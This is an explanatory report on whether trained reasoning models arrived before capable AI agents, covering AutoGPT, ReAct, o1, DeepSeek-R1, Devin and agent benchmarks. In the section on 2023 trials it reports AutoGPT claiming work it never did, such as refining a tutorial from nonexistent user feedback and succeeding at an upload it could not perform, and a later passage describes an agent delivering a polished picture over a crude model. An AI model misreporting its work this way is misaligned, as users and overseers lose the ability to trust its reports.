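# Whether reasoning models arrived before capable AI agents between 2023 and 2025

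## The claim that agents had to wait for reasoning

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses a model of this kind to reply to what a person types, then waits for the person to type again. In the spring of 2023, programmers started trying to make models keep working without waiting for a person. The best-known attempt was AutoGPT, which according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* was released on 30 March 2023 by Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas. A user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly had OpenAI's model GPT-4 choose a step and then carried it out. Although AutoGPT mostly failed at the jobs people gave it, *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reports that the project collected 44,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing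 site GitHub in seven days.

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers. During 2025 agents that people used for real work became common. This order suggests that agents failed in 2023 because models could not reason well enough, and worked in 2025 because by then models could. That explanation may be right, but it combines several claims, some much easier to establish than others, and the meaning of "reasoning" changed during this period.

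### Agents, scaffolds and tool calls

In this report, an agent is a language model that chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it has finished a task. The model itself only produces text. The scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model, turns that text into actions, runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages the memory and prompts. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request known as a tool call, such as the name of a search command followed by the words to search for. The scaffold carries out the request and pastes the result into the model's next prompt. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with its thoughts, actions and results.

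AutoGPT is a scaffold in this sense. It contained no new model. One cycle of it went roughly as follows, taking as an example the request for a vegan chocolate recipe in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, a programmer's walk through the code:

1. Before the loop starts, GPT-4 writes itself a role ("RecipeGPT") and a handful of goals.
2. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the role, the goals, a set of rules, a list of available commands and a summary of everything that has happened so far. On the first cycle the summary reads only "I was created".
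3. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format: a thought, the reasoning behind it, a short plan, a criticism of its own approach, a sentence for the user, and one command.
4. The scaffold reads the command and executes it. Here it is a web search.
5. The scaffold converts the prompt and the result into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings, and saves them in a database.
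6. For the next cycle it looks up the stored steps, has GPT-4 summarise them, and puts the summary into the new prompt.

The loop runs until GPT-4 issues a command that declares the task complete or the user interrupts.

One user captured the whole prompt on 18 April 2023 and posted it as *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023). The goals in this case were to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account and run multiple businesses. The prompt offered nineteen commands, including searching Google, reading and writing files, running code and starting further GPT agents. It gave a limit of about 4,000 words for short-term memory, and instructed the model to save anything important to a file at once and to criticise its own behaviour "constantly".

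The responses were often less impressive than the format. Xiao printed one step from an agent that was supposed to build a to-do-list website with Vue, a web development toolkit. The agent's thought was to check for a new version of Vue first, and its reasoning was that a current version would have the latest features and fixes. The criticism entry was "None", the plan had three lines, and the command was a Google search.

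BabyAGI, a script of about a hundred lines that the investor Yohei Nakajima published in the same weeks, kept a list of tasks. In each cycle it had the model carry out the first task, stored the result, and then had the model add new tasks based on that result and reorder the list. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, compared the two programs in *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations*. AutoGPT decided one step at a time, while BabyAGI planned a sequence, did the first item and replanned. LangChain's engineers suspected that the list helped, because they had noticed that agents working step by step sometimes drifted from their original objective after a few steps, though they called this evidence anecdotal. In its basic version, BabyAGI carried out a task only by having the model write some text about it.

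### Reasoning by prompt

Both programs relied on reasoning that the model wrote out, an idea that predated them. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that changing the prompt was enough to produce such reasoning. Prompts with examples usually gave the model some questions with their answers. Wei and colleagues gave it questions with worked solutions. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution works out that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. When asked a new question about a cafeteria's apples, a model that had seen only answers incorrectly wrote 27. After seeing the worked example, the same model wrote out 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

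Eight such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT models and Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more; smaller models wrote fluently but made no sense. The gain disappeared when Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, so extra room to compute did not explain it.

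In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues) took the step from thinking to acting. It started from an agent that picks each action from a set *A*, based on its context, meaning everything it has seen and done so far. It then enlarged the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is every possible piece of language. An action from *A*, such as a search, affects the outside world and returns an observation. A thought from *L* has no outside effect and returns no observation, but it is added to the context and can inform the next choice. The agent repeats the loop of thought, action and observation until it has an answer. AutoGPT's reply format was an elaborated version of this loop, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still uses it to answer questions about 3D printing.

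The thoughts helped PaLM a little on two tasks that involved looking things up in Wikipedia. It answered 27.4% of a set of multi-step questions correctly with thoughts and 25.7% without them, and checked 60.9% of factual claims correctly with thoughts and 58.9% without. The difference was much larger on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, at 71% with thoughts and 45% without, according to figures that TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, quotes from the study. Yao and colleagues also read a sample of the failed Wikipedia runs and attributed 47% of the failures to bad reasoning. That category included runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, a problem that AutoGPT users also encountered six months later.

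Even the ALFWorld result is in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts and found that the interleaved thoughts did not produce the score. The worked examples in the prompt closely resembled the test problems, and even swapping in synonyms upset the results. If that is correct, the most striking early evidence that reasoning helps agents act is partly evidence that agents do better when they can copy similar examples. It would also mean that AutoGPT was at a disadvantage, because its prompt contained a reply format but no worked examples.

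Reasoning in the weak sense, where a model writes down some thoughts because the prompt told it to, existed before AutoGPT, and AutoGPT used it. In April 2023, LangChain already defined an agent as a model that serves as a "reasoning engine" and is connected to tools and memory. The claim that agents had to wait for reasoning can therefore only be true of some stronger kind of reasoning.

### Reasoning by training

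The stronger kind of reasoning comes from training. A reasoning model is one trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

The most open account is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company took a model trained only to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A template required the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a simple program rewarded those that reached the right answer and followed the format. Nobody showed the model how to reason, and the reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained. During training, the model's reasoning grew longer, its use of the word "wait"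 rose sharply at one point, and it began to check its work and go back to try other approaches.

Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The template was in place from the beginning, so 15.6% is roughly what the model could do with only an instruction to think first. The rest came from training. (The R1 that DeepSeek released went through further stages, largely because this first version's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.) OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave a similar comparison for o1, which averaged 74% on the same exam, against 12% for the non-reasoning GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed much less about its method but described the same habits. o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was not working.

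People understandably thought of agents at once, because AutoGPT had lacked a model that could notice its own mistakes and try something else. But a competition problem is one question with one answer. In the training that DeepSeek describes for this first version, the model never had to run a command, read an error message and decide what to do about it. Experiments are needed to show whether skill at competition problems carries over to this kind of work.

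### What the claim says

In July 2024, before OpenAI had released either a reasoning model or an agent, it showed its employees a scale of AI progress that placed reasoning before agents. The five levels were chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, "reasoners" do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and "agents" can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf. OpenAI's executives thought the company was on level one and close to level two.

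On 18 September 2024, six days after OpenAI released its o1 preview, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at a T-Mobile event. According to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*, he placed o1 at the beginning of level two and said that the most exciting thing about level two was that it "enables level three relatively quickly". McKay, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level Three AI*, took this to mean that reasoners would help bring about agents.

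These statements are weak evidence that agents had to wait for reasoning. The company described its scale as a work in progress, and an item's place on a numbered list doesn't show that it depends on the items before it. Altman was forecasting his own product's development at an event where he was also promoting a partnership. Not everyone was waiting, either. Axios noted in the same report that Salesforce and others were pursuing a separate path by handing more decisions to agents directly.

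ReAct's lead author, Shunyu Yao, offers a better argument in the April 2025 essay *The Second Half*. Yao recalls training a language model to play text games in 2019. It needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not transfer to the next. Yao suggests that people do better with a new game because they can think as well as act. A player might reason that the dungeon is dangerous, so they need a weapon, and that since they see none, perhaps one is in a locked chest. Such thoughts draw on what a person has learned elsewhere, and a language model has learned a great deal from text. Reasoning lets the model use that knowledge in a new environment instead of starting afresh, or as Yao puts it, "language generalizes through reasoning in agents".

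Unlike the five levels, this gives a reason why reasoning should matter to agents. But Yao's recipe is language pre-training plus reasoning plus reinforcement learning, and the essay lists o1's successors, DeepSeek-R1, research agents and computer-using agents together as products of that recipe. On that account, reasoning models and capable agents may both result from the same training methods, in which case either could have arrived first.

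So the claim needs taking apart. It has at least three readings:

- Order: trained reasoning models appeared before capable agents did.
- Help: trained reasoning made agents better than they would otherwise have been.
- Necessity: with the methods of 2023 to 2025, nobody could have built a capable agent from a model without trained reasoning.

The claim that agents "had to wait" for reasoning means that capable agents needed reasoning models. This is stronger than claiming that reasoning models came first or that they helped agents, and it is the easiest of the three to refute, because a single capable agent running on a non-reasoning model would do it. Dates are enough to settle which came first, but not whether reasoning helped, since plenty of other things also improved between 2023 and 2025. Testing that requires changing the reasoning and holding the rest of the agent fixed. Reasoning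 models could have helped even if they were neither first nor necessary, because agents might have become capable without them and then improved further once they arrived.

### What else could have held agents back

Several other explanations compete with missing reasoning:

- Training: the models of 2023 had learned to continue text and to chat, and had had little practice at issuing commands and dealing with the results.
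- Scaffolds: the tools, prompts and error handling around the model were too crude for it to show what it could do.
- Memory: the model could see only a few thousand words at a time, and lost track of what it had done.
- Cost and speed: each step required a slow and expensive call to GPT-4, and Xiao put a small task of 50 steps at about $14.40.
- Step reliability: the chance that a single step contains no error that ruins the task was too low for a long run of steps to succeed.

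Observers at the time disagreed about whether agents were limited more by their reasoning or by their ability to act. Xiao blamed AutoGPT's narrow set of commands and GPT-4's limited reasoning about equally. Dan Chen of the investment firm Sequoia read the code of several agents and, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, called their reasoning "pretty good" but found their acting rudimentary. An agent would draw up a sensible plan for a daughter's birthday party and then try to open a file of her preferences that did not exist. Chen wanted better web browsing and better models, and suggested training on agents' trajectories.

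Some evidence supported that last suggestion. Yao and colleagues had found that, of four methods tested on smaller models, ReAct performed worst when the models were only prompted, but best after they were trained on just 3,000 successful trajectories. By the end of 2025, such training had become an industry. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* a supply chain of companies building environments in which models could practice web browsing and using Excel.

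The explanations overlap, and unreliable steps are especially hard to separate from poor reasoning. A model that catches its own errors will complete steps more reliably, so agents that failed because their steps were unreliable may have failed because they reasoned badly. But practice with the tools would also raise reliability, so unreliable steps don't necessarily indicate poor reasoning.

### What counts as a capable agent

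All three readings depend on what "capable" means, and much of the disagreement about agents comes from people using the word differently. From here on, this report uses three thresholds for "capable".

The product threshold is the lowest. An agent passes it when a company sells it to customers as something that works. AutoGPT did not pass, since Significant Gravitas described it to users as "Not a polished application or product, just an experiment". Passing this threshold is limited evidence that an agent is capable, because companies can sell things that do not work very well.

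An agent passes the benchmark threshold when it solves about half of a demanding test. The two most relevant benchmarks here are SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix 500 real software issues so that hidden tests pass, and GAIA, in which an assistant must answer questions that require browsing, files and several steps. Half is an arbitrary line, and an agent that fails half its tasks is still far from reliable enough for people to let it use their accounts unsupervised.

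An agent passes the work threshold if a person can hand it an ordinary piece of paid work, do something else, and come back to a result that needs no more checking than a competent colleague's would. This threshold is the closest to what people hoped for from AutoGPT, and the hardest to measure. OpenAI's level three is more demanding still, because it involves several days of independent action. An agent that could reliably finish an afternoon's bookkeeping would pass the work threshold but fall well short of level three.

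Whether reasoning models came before capable agents can depend on the threshold for "capable". If companies were selling working agents before September 2024, reasoning models did not come first by the product threshold, even if they did by the work threshold. The threshold also affects whether agents needed reasoning models at all. A non-reasoning model that fixes half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified shows that agents don't need reasoning to meet a benchmark threshold, but they may still need it to do paid work.

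## What was released when, from AutoGPT to the agent products of 2025

Whether reasoning models or capable agents came first depends on which of the three thresholds an agent must pass to count as capable. A start-up announced a commercial agent six months before the public could use a reasoning model. Forty days after the first reasoning model appeared, an agent solved about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but it ran on a model without reasoning training. In late 2025, more than a year after reasoning models became available, agents failed at almost all of the ordinary freelance work researchers gave them.

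The dates below are the days on which developers announced or released each system.

| Date | Release | What it was | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | AutoGPT | Free agent software running on GPT-4 | No |
| Around the start of April 2023 | BabyAGI | Free task-list script running on GPT-4 | No |
| 13 June 2023 | Function calling | OpenAI's built-in format for tool calls | No |
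| 12 March 2024 | Devin | Software engineering agent, by waitlist | Model not disclosed |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's model | No |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI's model, at first without browsing or file uploads | Yes |
| 22 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with computer use | Model that can operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, in beta | No |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Full version of o1-preview | Yes |
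| December 2024 | Devin, open to all | Same agent, without the waitlist | Model not disclosed |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 announced | OpenAI's model, for safety researchers only | Yes |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Model with downloadable weights | Yes |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI's web-browsing agent | In part: GPT-4o with added reinforcement learning |
| 2 February 2025 | Deep research | OpenAI's agent for writing researched reports | Yes, a version of o3 |
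| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code | Anthropic's programming agent, in preview | Optional: Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a thinking mode |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | Public release, with tools | Yes |
| 16 May 2025 | Codex | OpenAI's programming agent in the cloud | Yes, a version of o3 |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Operator and deep research combined | Yes |

Before September 2024, nothing in the table ran on a known reasoning model. From January 2025 onwards, every agent product had either some reasoning training or a thinking mode that users could turn on. Someone following the news could reasonably have concluded that reasoning had made agents possible, although the table contains only well-known releases, most of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a release date alone oversimplifies some of them.

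Individuals built the agents of 2023. Fortune reported on 15 April 2023 that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" to produce business ideas and marketing copy, and thought GPT-4 might be able to run the whole company. After he posted his prototype online and a friend named it BabyAGI, he decided it would work better on smaller tasks. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Fortune that a lot would depend on how robustly these agents handled unusual tasks from the public.

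AutoGPT's prompt asked GPT-4 to write its commands in a fixed format, and the scaffold could not use a reply that broke the format. OpenAI's function calling, released in June 2023, removed this source of trouble. A developer described the available tools in advance, and a version of GPT-4 trained for the purpose replied with the name of a tool and the details it needed. This improved how models acted fifteen months before o1-preview was released.

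When o1-preview arrived, it was poorly equipped for use in an agent. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, quoted OpenAI's warning that the model lacked features such as browsing the web and uploading files. Developers could not use function calling with it either. OpenAI added function calling for the full o1 on 17 December 2024. So part of the gap between the first reasoning model and the agents of 2025 may have been the time OpenAI took to connect its reasoning models to tools. A company with its own scaffold did not have to wait, and Cognition, the start-up behind Devin, had already tried o1-preview inside its agent.

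### Agents on sale

Wu (2024) announced Devin in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* on 12 March 2024, exactly six months before the release of o1-preview. Devin worked on an isolated computer with a command line, a code editor and a web browser. Wu called it "a tireless, skilled teammate" and reported that it had completed real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork. These claims were much stronger than those made for AutoGPT, which was presented as an experiment.

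Wu did not name the model behind Devin. The announcement credited "advances in long-term reasoning and planning" and described Cognition as a lab focused on reasoning, half a year before OpenAI used the word to promote o1. Cognition may have done some training of its own. But its *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* compared o1-preview with GPT-4o, which suggests but does not prove that Devin had until then relied on ordinary models like GPT-4o.

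Devin's staged release complicates treating it as the first agent product. In March 2024 interested customers could join a waitlist or write to Cognition, which let people in as it added capacity. Subscriptions opened to everyone in December 2024, according to *Testing Devin* (2024), a post by an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, which signed up on the first day. By then o1-preview had been out for about three months. Devin therefore came before any reasoning model was available if early access counts as selling a product, but after o1-preview if the product has to be on open sale.

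Anthropic's computer use feature is inconclusive evidence on whether reasoning models arrived before capable agents. From 22 October 2024, developers could pay to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet look at screenshots, move a cursor and type. The model had no reasoning training, but Anthropic called the feature experimental and warned that it made mistakes, so it was not presenting the feature as a reliable agent.

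Overall, product releases slightly favour the view that agents came before reasoning models. Cognition had demonstrated Devin publicly and begun giving customers access before any reasoning model was available to buy. This makes it hard to argue that companies needed reasoning models to offer an agent. Paying customers soon learned how well Devin worked, but its release alone does not show that it was capable.

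### Half of a benchmark

Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of the original SWE-bench, according to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% for models that had been told which files to edit. Devin's score was about seven times the previous best for a system working without that help, at a time when nobody could buy a reasoning model, but it still failed to resolve most of the issues.

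Later scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the test that OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released in August 2024. Some of the original issues had descriptions too vague to act on, or tests that rejected correct fixes, so programmers checked the issues in the new version for these faults. Agents tend to score higher on it, so Devin's 13.86% is not directly comparable with the figures that follow.

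The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, fixed 33.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The upgraded model that Anthropic released under the same name on 22 October fixed 49.0%. Anthropic said this was higher than the score of any other publicly available model, including o1-preview. Two months later OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, which the public could not yet use.

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 49% is close enough to meet a threshold of "about half". By this standard, a reasoning model did come first, since o1-preview was released forty days before Anthropic's upgrade. But agents did not need reasoning models to reach the threshold, at least on this benchmark, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached it without one and was not built on o1-preview.

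Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no mode for producing a long chain of thought before it answered, as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did. Someone who believes that agents needed reasoning could still call it a reasoning model, because it could write short thoughts between its actions when asked, but GPT-4 had already done this in AutoGPT. Anthropic published little about how it trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the training may well have included reinforcement learning on programming tasks. If so, that would support training as the explanation for the model's ability as an agent.

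Fixing an issue in SWE-bench is an unusually convenient task because someone has already described the problem and the code is all in one place. The agent only has to pass a set of tests, which don't check whether a colleague would want to maintain the result. A non-reasoning model might manage half of these tasks and still be of little use in a job.

GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require browsing and working with files, is less helpful for deciding which came first. In February 2025, OpenAI reported an average score of 67% for deep research, its agent built on o3, and listed 64% for the best earlier system. That system had therefore passed 50% before OpenAI released deep research, but the scores don't show which model it used.

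### Ordinary paid work

Cognition sold Devin on roughly the promise behind the work threshold, so the experience of its early customers is a fair place to look.

Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) reported in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* that their team at the research company Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive.

The first attempts had gone well. Asked to copy data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet, Devin read the documentation for both services, guided a team member through the menus for setting up access, and produced a working script. The job took about an hour, but only a few minutes of a person's time. Another team member used a phone to have Devin build a planet tracker for debunking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. The third success, research into building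 a chat bot, was judged more generously. The sample code was partly wrong, but the person who asked for it mainly wanted the general idea.

In further tests by the team, Devin got stuck on a request to collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar. It spent more than a day trying to put several applications into a single deployment on a hosting service that does not allow this, and invented features the service did not have. A colour theme it built looked right until someone tried to change it and found that the colours came from the default settings. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a database check, then gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes.

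Husain and colleagues were most concerned that they could not predict which tasks would work, since tasks similar to the early successes also failed. This unpredictability matters more for the work threshold than the success rate does. If an owner knows which 15% of tasks an agent reliably completes, they can hand those over without checking the results. Otherwise, someone has to check every result, even those that look finished.

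The engineer at Liquid AI got similar results. Devin fully completed one of ten tasks on the company's chat application and partly completed another, at a cost of $212. The task it fully completed was the simplest of the ten, creating a stand-in for a database for testing.

These trials were small, and a different month or company might have given a different result. The people who ran them chose the tasks, knew their own code well and were new to the product. It's also unclear what the trials show about reasoning, because the users did not know which model Devin was using. Both trials ended after Cognition had tested o1-preview, so a reasoning model may have done some of the work.

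Four months after signing up, the same engineer was more positive. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) reports that Liquid AI had kept its subscription and that the engineer had learned to expect Devin to do 30–50% of the work on a task. When Devin struggled to test a complicated function, for example, it was better to split the function into smaller ones and have Devin test each separately. Such an agent can be worth its price, but it still falls short of the work threshold because a person has to notice when it is stuck and divide up the problem.

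In October 2025, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, introduced a much larger test, the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents projects that freelancers had completed for real clients. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. Together they took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 per project. The agent gets the client's brief and files. People then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a client would accept it as equal or better.

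The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six out of 240.

By that date, o1-preview had been out for thirteen months and o3 for six, so reasoning models came well before capable agents by the work threshold. If the lack of reasoning models had been the main thing keeping agents from paid work, those models should have brought agents closer to the threshold than 2.5% by then. Reasoning may have been necessary, but agents still lacked something else.

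The Remote Labor Index may be too harsh a test of what people used agents for in 2025. Most of those people were programmers, while much of the index involves 3D models, drawings, sound and video, which require an agent to operate professional software through a screen. An agent could have been ready for some paid programming and still have failed nearly every project in the index. The index is too easy in another respect. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike much of an ordinary job, and concludes that even high scores would not mean that agents could do whole occupations.

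Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Less than eight months earlier, the best score was 2.5%. The test setup also changed. The new runs gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this review improved results, so some of the increase comes from the scaffold and the budget.

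The same tests showed why a finished-looking result is not enough. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been based on was crude and misshapen. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had built to replace its human evaluators accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did. An employer who only glanced at the results might make the same mistake.

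*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest and by far the highest score, 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Fable 5.2's score means it produced acceptable work on roughly 99 of the 240 projects. An agent with that success rate is a serious competitor for some freelance jobs, though a client who could not tell in advance which work was acceptable would still have to check all of it.

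Tests closer to an office job give similar results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards the group applies to people. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Epoch's standards are high, and plenty of paid work is easier. Even so, if the best agents of late 2026 did not clearly pass the work threshold, those of 2025 are very unlikely to have passed it.

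### What dates cannot show

All of these comparisons use public dates, but companies work on their systems long before they release them. Metz notes that OpenAI published research in May 2023 in which it trained a model on mathematics by rewarding each correct step, instead of the usual approach of rewarding only a correct answer. OpenAI may not have used this method for o1, but the research shows that it was training models to reason within two months of AutoGPT's release, and sixteen months before it sold a reasoning model.

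Like reasoning models, agents were developed in private before their release. Cognition, for example, must have been working on Devin for some time before March 2024. If companies kept one kind of system private for longer than the other, the order of development could differ from the order of release. A gap of forty days is far too small to rule this out.

OpenAI's o3 existed months before its public release. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, reported that OpenAI unveiled the model on 20 December 2024, opened it only to safety researchers and gave no public release date. In February 2025 OpenAI began selling deep research, an agent that ran on a version of o3, and in April it put o3 on sale. The agent's public release therefore came ten weeks before that of the reasoning model it was built on, so the order of release dates doesn't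 show which depended on which.

Even a perfect record of companies' internal dates would not show what made capable agents possible. Between AutoGPT and the agents of 2025, the amount of text a model could take in at once grew from a few thousand words to well over a hundred thousand, the price of running models fell steeply, tool calls became a standard feature, and companies began to train models on the kind of work agents do. All of these changes came before or alongside the agent products of 2025, so the dates alone support function calling as the cause as well as they support reasoning.

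Release dates also can't show whether reasoning helped agents. They would be the same whether a reasoning model made Devin much better in December 2024 or made no difference to it.

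## How early agents failed, from records of their runs

A trajectory, the record of an agent's run, can show the step at which the agent went wrong, which a release date cannot. People have been reading trajectories since AutoGPT's first weeks, at first out of curiosity and later to sort failures into categories. If agents failed because they lacked reasoning, many of their runs should contain bad plans, wrong inferences and mistakes the model didn't detect. Failures caused by clumsy software or a short memory should look different, though in practice several causes can produce the same kind of failure.

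### The trials of 2023

A reviewer at Tom's Hardware spent a couple of weeks with AutoGPT and BabyAGI soon after they appeared and could not find one practical job that either did well. In the most successful run, AutoGPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to build a three-page website for Geek-in-Chief Designs, a web design company the reviewer had made up. The home page advertised a team of experienced developers that did not exist. The privacy policy listed names, addresses and browsing behaviour among the things the company might collect, although the reviewer had specified that it collected no user data.

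AutoGPT also reported work it had not done. While writing a Windows tutorial, it proposed testing the text on a sample group of users. The reviewer approved the step, and about ten seconds later AutoGPT reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received". It had no users to ask, and the text had barely changed. During the website run, it planned to upload the pages to a server, and its next thought referred to its "successes" with the transfer, although the reviewer had given it no login and knew of no command for uploading them.

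The reviewer's main complaint was that the agents never asked for more detail, as a human web designer would have. AutoGPT's prompt, which the AI researcher Lilian Weng (2023) reprinted in a survey of agents, instructs the model to make its decisions "without seeking user assistance". The lack of questions was therefore a result of the scaffold rather than poor judgement by GPT-4. The imaginary developers are harder to attribute to the prompt.

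BabyAGI had trouble keeping to its task. The reviewer asked it for five Windows guides. It listed five and wrote the first, but then drew up a new list instead of writing the second. It sometimes returned to a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It kept running and spending OpenAI credit until the reviewer stopped it. BabyAGI's design probably contributed, because the script had the model revise the list after every task.

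Many users complained about loops. Xiao described tweets from people who had left AutoGPT running all night and found it still stuck, and Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, reported that many developers had found it unsuitable for production use. Even after a successful run, AutoGPT could not save the steps for reuse, so in Xiao's example a user who had paid for a Christmas recipe would have to pay the same again for a Thanksgiving one. Some successes were smaller than advertised. New Atlas' *The insane promise* noted that a "whole website" in someone's tweet could turn out to be a contact form on a coloured background.

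All of this is anecdotal. People post their best and worst runs, and the Tom's Hardware reviewer used a mix of GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. But the loops weren't unique to AutoGPT. Weng describes Reflexion, an agent from March 2023 that stopped a run if it repeated an action several times in a row and got the same observation each time. On ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, Reflexion's runs failed this way more often than by taking too long.

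In June 2023 Weng named three limitations that the agents of the time had in common:

- Limited context: the history, instructions and results all had to fit into a small prompt. Looking up old steps in a database helped, but less than having the full text in the prompt would have.
- Weak long-term planning: models struggled to change a plan when they met an unexpected error, whereas people learn by trial and error.
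- An unreliable text interface: models made formatting mistakes and occasionally refused an instruction, so much of the code in these agents existed to interpret the model's replies.

Only the second of these is clearly about reasoning. The first is about memory. The third is largely a matter of training, and OpenAI had begun to address it ten days before Weng's survey by releasing function calling.

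### AutoGPT's scores on GAIA

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested AutoGPT more systematically. GAIA has 466 questions at three levels of difficulty. One level 1 question asks how many people enrolled in a particular 2018 clinical trial on acne patients, which a person can look up on a government website in about eight minutes. Level 3 questions can take a long series of steps and any number of tools. One of the six authors worked for AutoGPT, so the comparison is unlikely to have been designed to make AutoGPT look bad.

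| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.2 |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

AutoGPT scored 0.4% at level 2, answering one of 245 questions correctly. Across all three levels it got about 22 questions right, while GPT-4 without tools got about 20. AutoGPT was also slower than a person on level 1.

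The comparison with plugins is the most informative because plugins gave GPT-4 tools without AutoGPT's loop. At level 2, GPT-4 with plugins answered about 24 times as many questions as AutoGPT. GPT-4's reasoning was evidently good enough for those questions, so most of the difference must come from the scaffold and the tools. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the cause was the prompt and settings AutoGPT used to call GPT-4. They also saw GPT-4 with plugins recover from unhelpful results, which AutoGPT's users often could not get it to do. When asked about the object that hides James Bond at the end of *Goldfinger*, GPT-4 with plugins searched for the object's colour, read about the ending, and then searched for the colour of the parachute.

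This comparison makes the plugins look better than they were, because a person picked a suitable set for each question. GPT-4 got no level 3 questions right in any of the set-ups, while people got 87% of them right, so the comparison also does not show that better tools would have been enough.

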